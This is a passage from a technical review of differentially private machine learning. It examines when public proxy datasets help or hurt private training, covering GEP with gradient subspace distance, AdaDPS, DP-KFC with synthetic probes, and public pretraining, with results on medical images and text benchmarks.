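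Gu and colleagues report a single AUC for each source, with no measure of how much it varies between runs. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, warn that privacy noise adds randomness, so one lucky run can look like an improvement. They reproduced the reported results of all 11 private-training methods they retested, but the improvements fully carried over to other datasets or networks for only seven. Chance is still unlikely to explain a 16-point drop, since the standard deviation was below 0.2 points when Yu and colleagues repeated their last-layer runs five times. The gain from KagChest is probably real too, but less certain. The size of the CIFAR-100 drop might be quite different for another network or k.

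The loss also seems larger than missing directions alone would explain. If the CIFAR-100 subspace contained none of the X-ray gradient, GEP would be the same as DP-SGD with a clipping length of 1 and about 1.44 times as much noise. That much extra noise should reduce accuracy somewhat, but in Yu and colleagues' last-layer runs, DP-SGD lost only 2.3 points when ε was cut from 2 to 0.5.

A partial overlap could do more damage than no overlap, because clipping keeps up to three times as much of the gradient inside the public subspace as outside it. If the directions that X-rays share with photographs have little to do with disease, GEP would amplify them at the expense of the useful ones. A step size that suited the X-ray proxies may also have been wrong for CIFAR-100. Testing these guesses would require runs with other thresholds and a step size tuned separately for each proxy.

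### Mismatched proxies that helped

Gu and colleagues found no such harm on three standard image datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and Fashion-MNIST (grey-scale pictures of clothes). The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Private data | No public data | Same dataset as public data | Other public data |
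| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.16 | 57.64 | CIFAR-100: 58.63; SVHN: 56.75 |
| SVHN | 83.21 | 91.32 | CIFAR-100: 89.29; MNIST-M: 89.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.77 | 85.25 | Flowers: 84.54; MNIST: 83.91 |

MNIST-M consists of handwritten digits pasted onto patches of colour photographs. Every mismatched proxy did better than no proxy, by between 4.1 and 6.5 points, and for CIFAR-10 the slightly mismatched CIFAR-100 did better than held-out images from the private dataset. Yu and colleagues had also found that the choice of photograph collection made little difference. With CIFAR-10 as the private data at ε = 8, and random labels on the public images in each case, GEP reached 75.1% with public images from CIFAR-10, 74.7% with CIFAR-100 and 74.8% with ImageNet. Using correct labels for the CIFAR-10 images lowered the accuracy to 72.9%, perhaps because the network overfitted them.

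The experiments on the three standard datasets differ from the X-ray one in which part of the network learns. They trained small networks from scratch, with roughly 26,000 to 260,000 parameters. The networks' early layers have to learn to detect edges and patches of colour, and almost any set of pictures produces gradients that push them towards this. Yu and colleagues found that a subspace of random directions, by contrast, missed over 95% of the gradient on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

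In the X-ray experiment, the network could already detect edges, and only the last layer was learning. Each example's gradient in that layer is its prediction error multiplied by the 2,048 features that the earlier layers compute from the image. The directions GEP found in CIFAR-100 were therefore combinations of features that vary between photographs of things like fish and chairs. Such a network computes similar features for all X-rays, and the signs of disease may lie in features that hardly vary between photographs. This explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it directly.

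The X-ray runs also used only 100 directions, whereas Yu and colleagues chose between 500 and 2,000 for the larger of the small networks. A larger subspace is less likely to leave out important directions.

The baseline may account for some of the contrast too. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, with the same network design, Yu and colleagues' DP-SGD reached 43.6% and Gu and colleagues' reached 52.16%, while the two groups' best GEP results were 59.7% and 58.63%. The better baseline reduced GEP's advantage from 16.1 points to 6.5, and a still better one might reduce it further. Bao and Bindschaedler list a version of DP-SGD, with careful tuning and data augmentation, that reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without public data, compared with 74.9% for GEP. The networks differed, so this isn't a proper no-transfer baseline, but it leaves open whether the mismatched proxies would have beaten DP-SGD after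 equally careful tuning.

### Gradient subspace distance

Gu and colleagues proposed gradient subspace distance (GSD) to identify unsuitable public datasets, such as CIFAR-100 for chest X-rays, before training. GSD compares the main gradient directions of the private data with those of a candidate public dataset.

The calculation takes one batch from each dataset, gives the images random labels and computes each image's gradient on the same network. The gradients from each dataset form a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each parameter. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, finds the k directions along which the rows are longest overall, called the top k singular vectors. Each direction has a singular value, which is the square root of the sum of the rows' squared lengths along it.

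The next step is to measure the angles between the two sets of directions. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to θ_k. Then

GSD = √(sin²θ₁ + sin²θ₂ + … + sin²θ_k).

In the two-parameter example, the private gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have singular values of √18 ≈ 4.24 along (1, 0) and √2 ≈ 1.41 along (0, 1), so with k = 1 the private subspace is the line along (1, 0). The public subspace is the line along (0.8, 0.6). GSD is the sine of the angle between these two lines, which is 0.6. It would be 0 if the lines coincided and 1 if they were perpendicular.

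The formula can give values up to √k for k directions. Gu and colleagues used k = 16 for the distances, so the values could reach 4, but none of the distances they reported exceeds 1. They may have divided by √k.

The gradients change as the network learns, so a strict application of the method would recompute the distance at every training step. Gu and colleagues compute it once, before training. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 without privacy, the ranking of the candidate datasets stayed the same almost throughout. For ChestX-ray14, the ranking was also the same on two different networks. The distances to held-out X-rays, KagChest and CIFAR-100 were 0.39, 0.52 and 0.58 on a small network with about 30,000 parameters, and 0.15, 0.36 and 0.55 on the pretrained ResNet152. The distances separate the X-rays from the photographs much more clearly on the pretrained network, which somewhat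 supports the explanation based on its features.

In all four preconditioning experiments, the public dataset with the smaller distance gave the more accurate model. This held even for CIFAR-10, which was oddly closer to CIFAR-100 (0.20) than to its own held-out images (0.24).

GSD ranks proxies well, but it does not show whether a given proxy will hurt performance. MNIST, at a distance of 0.50 from Fashion-MNIST, raised accuracy by 4.1 points, while CIFAR-100, at 0.55 from ChestX-ray14, lowered AUC by 16.1. These distances come from different networks and may not be comparable, so they do not establish a fixed cut-off. GSD also gives no distance for training without public data. A hospital whose best proxy has a distance of 0.5 would still have to run DP-SGD to find out whether the proxy helps, and that run would use some of the privacy budget.

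### The excess-risk bound

Gu and colleagues support GSD with a theorem about GEP. Its first step limits how much of the private gradient matrix lies outside the public subspace. The size of the missing part, measured by its largest singular value, is at most

√2 × s₁ × GSD + s₍k+1₎,

where s₁ is the largest singular value of the private gradient matrix and s₍k+1₎ is the first one that the top k directions leave out. The first term comes from the angle between the subspaces. The second would remain even with a perfect proxy, because k directions cannot hold the whole gradient. In the two-parameter example the limit is 3.6 + 1.41 ≈ 5.0, and the actual size is about 2.8.

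The second step uses a result from Yu and colleagues. The excess risk is the trained model's loss minus the lowest loss any setting of the parameters could achieve. With n private examples and d parameters, its expected value is at most of the order of

√(k log(1/δ)) / (nε) + D × √(d log(1/δ)) / (nε).

D is the square of the limit above, averaged over the training steps. If GSD is small and the gradients have few important directions, D is small. The bound then depends mainly on k and hardly on the size of the network.

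Like Ben-David and colleagues' upper bound, this one cannot prove negative transfer or easily rule it out. The corresponding bound for DP-SGD is √(d log(1/δ)) / (nε), so GEP has the smaller bound only if D is below about 1. If 1,000 examples have gradients of length 1 that all point the same way, s₁ is about 32, and D is below 1 only if GSD is below about 0.02. The smallest GSD in any of the experiments was 0.15. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the bound does not explicitly improve on the earlier result for DP-SGD.

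The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. That is reasonable for the X-ray model, which trained only a last layer on top of fixed features, but it does not hold for the networks trained from scratch. The theorem uses the distance at every step, whereas the experiments measured it once.

### Comparison with Task2Vec

*Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019), an earlier method for comparing datasets, failed to flag the harmful proxy. It starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrains the last layer on each dataset, using the true labels. It then estimates how strongly the network's predictions respond to a small change in each of the other weights (the Fisher information) and averages these estimates over the weights in each image filter. This gives each dataset a list with one number per filter. The distance between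 two datasets is an angle-based measure of how different their lists are.

Gu and colleagues measured a Task2Vec distance of 0.052 between ChestX-ray14 and its own held-out images. The distance was 0.16 both to KagChest, a set of children's chest X-rays, and to CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs, yet KagChest raised the AUC while CIFAR-100 reduced it to chance. For HAM10000, a private set of skin-lesion images, the Task2Vec distance to KagChest was even smaller than the distance to a second set of skin lesions.

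Part of the reason may be that Task2Vec measures how much each filter matters but discards the direction of the gradient. Suppose the private gradients all lie along (1, 1) and the public ones along (1, −1). The average squared gradient for each parameter is 1 for both, so their Task2Vec-style vectors would be identical and the distance between them would be zero. But the two gradient directions are perpendicular, so GSD would be 1, and GEP with this public data would put the whole private gradient into the remainder.

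The comparison is a little unfair to Task2Vec, which is meant for choosing a pretrained network. Achille and colleagues call their symmetric distance ill-suited to that job, because a varied source dataset such as ImageNet often makes better pretraining data than a close but simple one. They offer an asymmetric score instead, which subtracts a term for the source's complexity. This correction would be unlikely to help here, because CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, is probably more complex than KagChest, and the asymmetric score would then rank CIFAR-100 as the closer of the two.

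### Objections to GSD

Choosing a public dataset by GSD requires the gradients of private images, and Gu and colleagues computed all their reported distances without privacy protection. They argue that the leak is about as small as the one from tuning settings such as the step size on private data, which researchers usually ignore. Choosing one of three public datasets reveals very little, but an unprotected choice has no finite ε under the formal definition of differential privacy. If one patient's scan tips the choice from KagChest to CIFAR-100, including that scan raises the probability of choosing CIFAR-100 from 0 to 1.

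*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) audits a different selection procedure, which learns how much weight to give each of several public sources for pretraining. With privacy noise at a nominal ε of 1, simulated attacks demonstrated a leak equivalent to at most ε = 0.131. Without the noise, they demonstrated leaks of up to ε = 5.6. A set of weights can reveal more than a single choice, so GSD probably leaks less than this procedure, but selecting public data without privacy noise can still leak private information.

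Gu and colleagues describe a private version of GSD that uses a randomised method to find the private directions. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody has validated it in experiments, and its accuracy guarantee covers only k = 1. The guarantee also requires a number of private examples proportional to the number of parameters. With 28,000 parameters, ε = 1 and the most favourable gradients possible, it would require about 75 million private images to estimate the distance to within 0.1, roughly a thousand times the size of the ChestX-ray14 training set. The method might work with far fewer, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem does not guarantee that a hospital could use it with a smaller dataset.

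Chen and colleagues also argue that GSD cannot distinguish between sources that share the same inputs. Their candidates came from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays labeled for 14 findings. Each finding defines a source with the same images but different labels. GSD replaces the real labels with random ones, so all 14 sources are the same distance from the private data, apart from chance differences in the random labels. GSD could at most have helped them choose between CheXpert as a whole and another collection.

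The source's labels can matter in pretraining because the network learns from them. A source labelled for an enlarged heart may be much more useful than one labelled for fractures. In preconditioning, GEP gives its public images random labels, so two sources with the same images would yield the same public subspace, and it would make no difference which one the hospital chose.

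## Tissue image models preconditioned with handwritten digits

Gradient Embedding Perturbation (GEP) favours a small set of directions, and it reduced a chest X-ray model to chance (an AUC of 48.80%) when everyday photographs were the proxy. Other preconditioners rescale every direction, enlarging those in which private gradients are weak and shrinking those in which they are strong, so that the privacy noise damages all of them equally. The proxy is used to identify the weak directions. *DP-KFC* (Molina Van den Bosch, Taiello and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with cancer tissue as the private images and handwritten digits as the proxy.

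### Equal noise and unequal gradients

The loss of a neural network usually rises much more steeply in some directions than in others. Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta (2025), in *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers*, use a model with only two parameters, x and y, to show why this matters. Its loss on a training example (a, b) is

½ c₁ (x − a)² + ½ c₂ (y − b)².

Let c₁ = 10 and c₂ = 1, and draw a and b from a standard normal distribution. At the best parameters, x = y = 0, the gradient is (−10a, −b). The second moments (average squares) of its entries are 100 and 1.

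Ordinary gradient descent is slow on this loss because it uses one step size for both parameters. A step size of 0.1 brings x to its best value in one step but removes only a tenth of the remaining error in y at each step, so y needs 22 steps to lose 90% of its error. Any step size above 0.2 makes x diverge. The engineers could run more steps if they were training without privacy, but in private training the privacy budget limits the number of steps.

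DP-SGD adds another difficulty because its noise is equally strong in every entry of the gradient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every example's gradient is about (10, 1), that the engineers clip gradients to length 1, and that the noise in the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 0.05 per entry. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio in the steep direction (x) and the shallow direction (y).

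| Second moments used for scaling | Scaled gradient | After clipping | Signal ÷ noise, steep | Signal ÷ noise, shallow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (DP-SGD) | (10, 1) | (0.995, 0.0995) | 20 | 2 |
| (100, 1), correct | (1, 1) | (0.707, 0.707) | 14 | 14 |
| (1, 100), reversed | (10, 0.1) | (1.00, 0.01) | 20 | 0.2 |

The preconditioner divides each entry by the square root of its second moment. With the correct values it divides by 10 and 1, which makes the entries equal. The shallow direction then has seven times the signal-to-noise ratio it has under DP-SGD, while the steep direction's ratio falls by less than a third.

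If the proxy's second moments are (1, 100), the preconditioner leaves the steep entry unchanged and divides the shallow one by 10. The scaled second moments are 100 and 0.01, so their ratio rises from 100 to 10,000. Clipping shortens the whole gradient because of its steep entry, which leaves the shallow signal at a fifth of the noise. Raising the clipping threshold would not help, because the noise grows in proportion to it. Averaging over more steps would eventually help, but matching DP-SGD in the shallow direction would take about 100 times as many steps.

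However, a proxy can be quite wrong and still be useful. A proxy with second moments of (4, 1) would understate the true ratio 25-fold, but scaling with it would still raise the shallow signal from 2 to 3.9 times the noise. In this example, scaling makes the gradient less uneven whenever the proxy's ratio is between 1 and 10,000, so the proxy has to identify the steep direction correctly without exaggerating the difference too much.

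### AdaDPS

Li, Zaheer and colleagues (2022), in *Private Adaptive Optimization with Side information*, proposed AdaDPS, a preconditioner of this simple kind. It keeps one scale for each parameter. In the version they mainly tested, each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the average gradient ĝ over a small batch of public examples.
2. Update a running average v of the squared entries of ĝ, and set A = √v plus a small constant.
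3. Divide each private example's gradient by A, entry by entry.
4. Clip, add noise and take a step, as in DP-SGD.

The scales depend on public data and the current weights, which earlier private steps have already protected, so computing them uses none of the privacy budget. Dividing the gradient by A and then adding equal noise has the same effect as adding noise proportional to A and then dividing. Parameters with large gradients therefore receive more noise, which they can tolerate.

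To prove that the method converges, Li and colleagues assume that public and private gradients are similar. With g for the average private gradient, there must be a constant a between 0 and 1 such that, for every parameter and at every step,

a ĝ² ≤ g² ≤ ĝ² / a.

If the two datasets gave identical gradients, a would be 1. With squared entries of (100, 1) for the private gradient and (1, 100) for the public one, a can be at most 0.01. One term of the convergence bound is proportional to 1/a, so that term would be at least 100 times as large as for a perfect proxy.

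The assumption is very strict because it requires the private gradient to be zero for every parameter whose public gradient is exactly zero. The text experiments must have violated it often. In a logistic regression on word counts, the weight for a word missing from the public batch has a public gradient of zero, and the public set held only about 250 reviews for a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

AdaDPS still worked well with mismatched public data when Li and colleagues trained a model to classify private IMDB film reviews as positive or negative at ε = 1.5. DP-SGD reached 63% accuracy. AdaDPS reached 80% with held-out film reviews as the public data and 79% with Amazon product reviews, so the mismatch reduced the 17-point gain by one point. With only about ten film reviews as public data, accuracy was still 75%.

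A version with no public examples, which set each word's scale from its frequency, also reached 75%. This suggests that product reviews were such a good substitute because the preconditioner mostly depends on which words are common, and those are largely the same in product and film reviews.

### Kronecker factors and synthetic probes

Scaling each parameter separately cannot correct every kind of stretch. Suppose two weights in an image model are applied to neighbouring pixels, which nearly always have similar brightness. Their gradients rise and fall together, so the loss is steep along the sum of the two weights and shallow along their difference. If each gradient has a second moment of 1 and the average of their product is 0.98, the second moments along the sum and difference directions are 1.98 and 0.02, a ratio of 99. This is about as bad as in the earlier example, but AdaDPS would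 change nothing because it uses only the second moment of each parameter's gradient, and both are 1.

Correcting this takes a matrix that records how every pair of gradient entries varies together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its matrix would have a trillion entries. DP-KFC uses an older approximation, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), which relies on the structure of a layer's gradient. For one example, the gradient is δaᵀ, where a lists the layer's inputs, or activations, and δ lists the rates at which the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. KFAC treats a and δ as independent and stores two much smaller matrices:

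A = average of aaᵀ, G = average of δδᵀ.

In the example each has a million entries. (This A is a matrix for one layer, unlike the list of scales in AdaDPS.) The full matrix is then approximately the Kronecker product of A and G, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of G. DP-KFC scales each private gradient to

G^(−½) (δaᵀ) A^(−½),

and then clips it and adds noise. The inverse square root does the job that dividing by 10 and 1 did in the two-parameter example. The full inverse, which standard non-private methods use, would divide by 100 and 1. It would turn (10, 1) into (0.1, 1) and so reverse the imbalance.

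Molina Van den Bosch and colleagues also add a small constant to the diagonal of A and G. This damping limits how much the preconditioner can enlarge a direction in which the proxy shows almost no activity. Very heavy damping makes the scaling the same in all directions and turns the method back into DP-SGD, so damping works rather like the weight on the registry average in the blood-marker problem. Accuracy hardly changed across the damping values they tested, but those tests used synthetic probes. Whether heavier damping would protect a model from a badly matched public dataset is an open question.

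Molina Van den Bosch and colleagues compute the two matrices from a public dataset in a version they call Public DP-KFC. Their main proposal needs no dataset and instead runs the network on pink noise, which consists of random images that vary more at coarse scales than at fine ones. Natural photographs have roughly the same balance of coarse and fine variation, but pink noise contains no objects or edges. The labels are random, and the method periodically recomputes the matrices as the weights change.

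The theoretical case for these probes comes from studies of very wide, deep networks, where the typical size of the activations settles towards a value that depends on the network's design and hardly at all on the input. Noise can therefore be used to predict how large the activations and gradients in each layer will be. The theorem that extends this result from size to the full pattern of stretching has only a sketched proof and holds for very deep networks. The image model in the measurements below had only four layers, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theory.

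Pink noise is itself a proxy, and using it assumes something about the private images. On MNIST at ε = 2, white noise, which has equal variation at every scale, gave accuracy 3 to 5 points lower than a suitable pink noise. The best probes for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 all had somewhat less fine detail than standard pink noise.

### Digits as a proxy for tissue

The transfer experiment used MNIST digits as the proxy for two private datasets, Fashion-MNIST and PathMNIST, at ε = 1. Fashion-MNIST is the closer match because, like MNIST, it consists of grey-scale objects centred on a black background. PathMNIST contains small image patches of colorectal cancer tissue, which have texture throughout and no central object. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

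| Method | Source of the preconditioner | Fashion-MNIST | PathMNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DP-SGD | None | 83.5 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 2.3 |
| AdaDPS | MNIST | 84.7 ± 0.3 | 70.5 ± 2.0 |
| AdaDPS | Pink noise | 84.2 ± 0.5 | 71.2 ± 1.9 |
| Public DP-KFC | MNIST | 87.6 ± 0.2 | 73.4 ± 1.3 |
| Synthetic DP-KFC | Pink noise | 87.8 ± 0.2 | 78.2 ± 1.9 |
| Oracle | Unprotected private data | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 78.4 ± 1.7 |

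On the tissue images, Public DP-KFC, which preconditions with handwritten digits, was 4.9 points more accurate than DP-SGD, the no-transfer baseline. It was 4.8 points less accurate than the synthetic version, which uses pink noise. Molina Van den Bosch and colleagues describe this shortfall as negative transfer, but it is lost benefit, because the digits still improved on the baseline. With ten runs per method, chance is unlikely to explain either difference. An oracle preconditioner gained 9.9 points over DP-SGD, so the digits captured about half of the available gain and the pink noise almost all of it.

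AdaDPS gained much less than DP-KFC from both digits and pink noise, and its results with the two sources were too close to separate. A preconditioner with one scale per parameter may hold too little information for the choice of proxy to matter much. DP-KFC only partly fits the dilemma that Jiang and colleagues described for aggressive methods. It gained more from a good source, but it beat the more cautious AdaDPS even with the mismatched digits.

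It is unclear whether DP-SGD was tuned as much as the other methods. Molina Van den Bosch and colleagues state in one place that they tuned every method separately for their main benchmarks, and in another that all methods shared the same settings. Shared settings could put DP-SGD at a disadvantage, because scaling changes the gradients' lengths and therefore the best clipping threshold. In a separate search with 150 trials per method at ε = 2, the synthetic version led DP-SGD on Fashion-MNIST by 2.8 points, compared with 4.3 in the transfer experiment at ε = 1. That search did not include PathMNIST, where the 4.9-point gain from the digits might also shrink with better tuning.

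All this evidence comes from small models and short runs. The MNIST network in the paper has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by two fully connected layers, and trains for five epochs (passes through the data). DP-KFC also processes about 2.2 times fewer examples per second than DP-SGD. Molina Van den Bosch and colleagues consider this slowdown acceptable because the privacy budget, not computing time, limits the number of steps.

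### How mismatched images distort the two factors

To find out why a proxy loses accuracy, Molina Van den Bosch and colleagues compared its matrices with those from the private data throughout training. They used MNIST as the private dataset, Fashion-MNIST as a matched proxy and CIFAR-10 photographs as a mismatched one. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices give all directions the same relative importance, whatever their overall size, and relative error, which also counts differences in size.

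The gradient matrix G was about equally accurate for every source. The errors in δ depend mainly on the weights between a layer and the output, and partly on the private labels, which none of the sources can supply. The accuracy of the activation matrix A depended much more on the source. Its relative error at times rose by orders of magnitude with CIFAR-10 but stayed below 0.5 with pink noise. The proposed explanation is that the filters learn to respond to patterns in the private images, and photographs contain strong edges and textures, which pink noise lacks, that activate some of these filters far more than digits do.

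If the proxy makes the activations in one direction ten times too large, the matching entry of A is 100 times too large, and the preconditioner shrinks the gradient in that direction ten times too much. Inflating all activations by the same factor would do no harm, because the clipping threshold and step size could make up for it. But DP-KFC clips the gradients of all layers together, so if the proxy inflates one layer's activations more than the rest, that layer gets a smaller share of the clipped gradient but the same noise per weight as the others.

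In the first convolutional layer, the synthetic matrices had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the private ones, while the similarity for CIFAR-10 was near 0.6. In the deepest layers, the similarity was below about 0.6 for every source. The probes in those layers give roughly the right scale but not the right directions.

Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, reduces the inflation by rescaling each example's activations to an average of zero and a variance of one before they enter the next block. In a small vision transformer trained on MNIST, the relative errors of the sources were much closer together, and Fashion-MNIST did as well as pink noise or slightly better. CIFAR-10 was still the worst on both measures. Normalisation fixes the size of the activations, but it does not make photographs vary in the same directions as digits.

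These measurements explain one kind of mismatch, which may not be the kind in the tissue experiment. There the private images were richly textured and the proxy images were simple. Large areas of a digit image are plain black, so digits would more likely produce too little activity in some directions than too much. The preconditioner would then amplify those directions excessively, up to the limit set by damping. Molina Van den Bosch and colleagues did not track the matrices on PathMNIST, so the cause of the 4.8-point loss is unknown.

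### Where real proxies did better than noise

Molina Van den Bosch and colleagues write in their introduction that their method "strictly dominates" preconditioners built from public data, but their benchmarks contradict this. The table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 1 for four more pairs of datasets.

| Private data | Proxy | No proxy | Public DP-KFC | Synthetic DP-KFC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
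| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 91.7 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 57.6 |
| Stack Overflow posts | News articles | 89.5 | 96.1 | 91.8 |
| IMDB film reviews | News articles | 82.9 | 85.1 | 85.1 |

The public proxy was clearly better than synthetic probes on two of the four pairs and practically tied on the other two. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, it was better by 4.3 points, nearly as large as the synthetic probes' lead on PathMNIST. The proxy there was news articles, which closed much more of the gap to non-private training than the synthetic probes did, even though they are not an obvious match for programming questions. Non-private training reached about 99%, which is so high for next-word prediction that it suggests an easier version of the task than usual. The public proxy also beat training without a proxy on all four pairs, as it did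 on Fashion-MNIST and PathMNIST, so none of the six is a case of negative transfer.

For text, the synthetic probes are random sequences of words with the model's structural markers in their usual places. Real text, such as a news article on any subject, has ordinary grammar and common words, so it uses only a small part of the space of possible word sequences, and random words fall outside it. Drawing words in proportion to their frequency might be an easy way to close part of this gap, since word frequencies alone gave AdaDPS most of its gain on film reviews. The paper's main text describes drawing words this way, but its pseudocode draws all words with equal probability, and its discussion of future work suggests adding word frequencies.

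In both the Stack Overflow model and the chest X-ray model, only the last layer of a pretrained network was trained. The mismatch was disastrous for the X-ray model, which used GEP with photographs, but hardly noticeable for the Stack Overflow model, which used DP-KFC with news articles. The difference in methods may explain this, but news articles and programming questions may also be much closer to each other in a pretrained language model's features than photographs and X-rays are in an image model's. Telling these explanations apart would require running both methods on the same pairs of datasets, which nobody has done.

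### Scaling before the noise and after it

AdaDPS and DP-KFC both scale the gradients before adding noise. The simplest private versions of adaptive optimizers such as Adam, the usual choice for language models, scale them afterwards, so the noise distorts their estimates of the second moments. If the noise in the two-parameter example has a standard deviation of 10, the second moments change from (100, 1) to (200, 101). Their square roots are then about 14.1 and 10, so Adam scales the steep and shallow directions almost alike.

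Well-matched public data could provide a clean estimate, but Ganesh and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal if the scaling comes after the noise. In their two-parameter model, there is another dataset, with more varied examples, whose gradients without any privacy noise have the same distribution as the noisy gradients here. On that dataset Adam would use (200, 101). An optimizer with the clean estimate would therefore use (100, 1) on one problem and (200, 101) on the other, although the gradients it receives have the same distribution in both. Scaling before adding the noise avoids this conflict. The noise, measured in the original units, is then ten times as strong in the steep direction as in the shallow one, so the noisy second moments keep the ratio of 100 to 1 and the clean estimate fits them.

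They tested this by training TinyBERT, a language model with about 4.4 million trainable parameters, on abstracts of scientific papers. The clean estimates came from unprotected private gradients, so they serve as an oracle for what any proxy could contribute to this kind of scaling. The table gives the test loss (lower is better). The correlated noise in the middle row partly cancels between steps.

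| Noise | Scaled after noise, noisy estimate | Scaled after noise, clean estimate | Scaled before noise, noisy estimate | Scaled before noise, clean estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, ε ≈ 149 | 3.251 | 3.251 | 3.097 | 3.071 |
| Correlated, ε = 10 | 3.493 | 3.497 | 3.423 | 3.302 |
| Independent, ε = 10 | 3.697 | 3.697 | 3.659 | 3.659 |

Perfect knowledge of the second moments did not help when the scaling came after the noise. When the scaling came before the noise, the clean estimate helped in two of the three settings, but the gain was large only with correlated noise.

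Li and colleagues observed a more damaging version of the same effect when they trained a network to reconstruct MNIST digits. AdaDPS had a test loss of 0.036 and DP-SGD had 0.050. A version of Adam that used public data to scale the gradients after noise was added had a loss of 0.064, worse than DP-SGD, which used no public data. Mismatch cannot explain this result, because the public data was drawn at random from the training set. The order of scaling and noise may not be the whole cause, since this variant also mixed public gradients into its updates.

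The best private method in the TinyBERT experiment uses no public data. It scales gradients before privatizing them, using second moments estimated from the noisy private gradients of earlier steps. For the simple case of a constant gradient, Ganesh and colleagues show that this estimate converges in expectation to the true value times 1 / (1 − σ²/B²), where σ is the noise multiplier and B the batch size. The factor is the same for every parameter, so it preserves the ratios between them. Ganesh and colleagues regard preconditioning with public data mainly as a benchmark, because public data from the same distribution as the private data are rarely available.

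Optimizers that correct for the privacy noise without a proxy are harder for a proxy to beat than DP-SGD. One example is DP-AdamBC, which subtracts the noise's expected contribution from Adam's estimates. On MNIST at ε = 1, Molina Van den Bosch and colleagues got 94.0% with DP-AdamBC, compared with 91.7% for DP-SGD, 94.2% for their synthetic probes and 95.3% for the Fashion-MNIST proxy. They did not report results for such an optimizer on PathMNIST. If one exceeded the digits' 73.4% there, a hospital would do better without the digits, even though the digits beat DP-SGD.

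DP-AdamBC's success on a small network may not carry over to larger ones. In TinyBERT, the same subtraction left 45% to 50% of the second-moment estimates negative in most training steps. At ε = 10 with independent noise, its loss was 3.727, slightly worse than ordinary private Adam's 3.697.

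## Public pretraining before private fine-tuning

Pretraining on public data sets only the starting weights of a private model, but it can help far more with differential privacy than without it. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, cite a benchmark in which models write descriptions of table entries, scored out of 100 on how closely they match human ones. Without differential privacy, starting from the language model GPT-2 instead of random weights raised the score from 65.7 to 69.5. With differential privacy at ε = 8, it raised the score from 24.3 to 63.2.

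### Second-phase pretraining

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large network on a dataset of their choice, so most download weights that someone else trained, often on ImageNet. Gu and colleagues added a second phase in which researchers can choose the public dataset. They train a small part of the downloaded network on that dataset without noise, then fine-tune the same part on the private data with DP-SGD. In two convolutional networks, ResNet152 and DenseNet121, the trainable part was the last layer and one or two others. In a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches, they used LoRA, which freezes the downloaded weights and adds to them the product of two thin trainable matrices.

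The private dataset was either ChestX-ray14 or HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 skin-lesion images. The matched proxy was 2,000 held-out X-rays or 300 held-out lesion images. The related proxy was KagChest for the X-rays and KagSkin, a set of images of benign and malignant moles, for the lesions. The table gives AUC in per cent at ε = 2.

| Private data | Network | No second phase | Held-out matched data | Related proxy | CIFAR-100 photographs | Chest X-rays (KagChest) |
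| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions | ResNet152 | 85.55 | 86.83 | 85.95 | 85.49 | 85.41 |
| Skin lesions | DenseNet121 | 85.40 | 87.06 | 85.53 | 84.92 | 84.88 |
| Skin lesions | Vision transformer | 73.67 | 84.94 | 81.23 | 77.07 | 78.65 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet152 | 66.82 | 67.48 | 67.27 | 66.57 | as related proxy |
| Chest X-rays | DenseNet121 | 67.47 | 67.53 | 67.40 | 67.28 | as related proxy |
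| Chest X-rays | Vision transformer | 70.93 | 72.99 | 71.86 | 70.84 | as related proxy |

The runs in the "no second phase" column also start from downloaded weights, so the table measures only what the second phase adds. Using CIFAR-100 in that phase gave results below this baseline in five of six rows, but never by more than half a point. The largest loss from any proxy was 0.52 points, from pretraining on chest X-rays before fine-tuning on skin lesions. With Gradient Embedding Perturbation (GEP), the preconditioning method, using CIFAR-100 as the proxy had lowered the X-ray model's score by 16.1 points.

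Part of the reason is that private fine-tuning can undo a bad start, whereas GEP distorts the gradients that would correct it. The second phase also seems to have moved the convolutional networks very little. It used the Adam optimizer with a step size of 0.00005, which is roughly the most Adam changes a weight in one step, so 100 steps would have moved a weight by about 0.005 at most. A start so close to the ImageNet weights can do little harm or good, and even matched data gained these networks only 0.06 to 1.7 points. For the vision transformer, the step size was 60 times larger, and the gains from matched data were 2.1 and 11.3 points.

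Every proxy, including the everyday photographs, helped the vision transformer on skin lesions. Its baseline of 73.67% was about 12 points below the convolutional networks' baselines, which suggests that it was weak. One of LoRA's two matrices usually starts at zero, so at first the other has a zero gradient and receives only privacy noise. Almost any public training would get the network past this stage. Gu and colleagues used the same private step size and clipping threshold for every network, and tuning them separately might have closed some of the gap.

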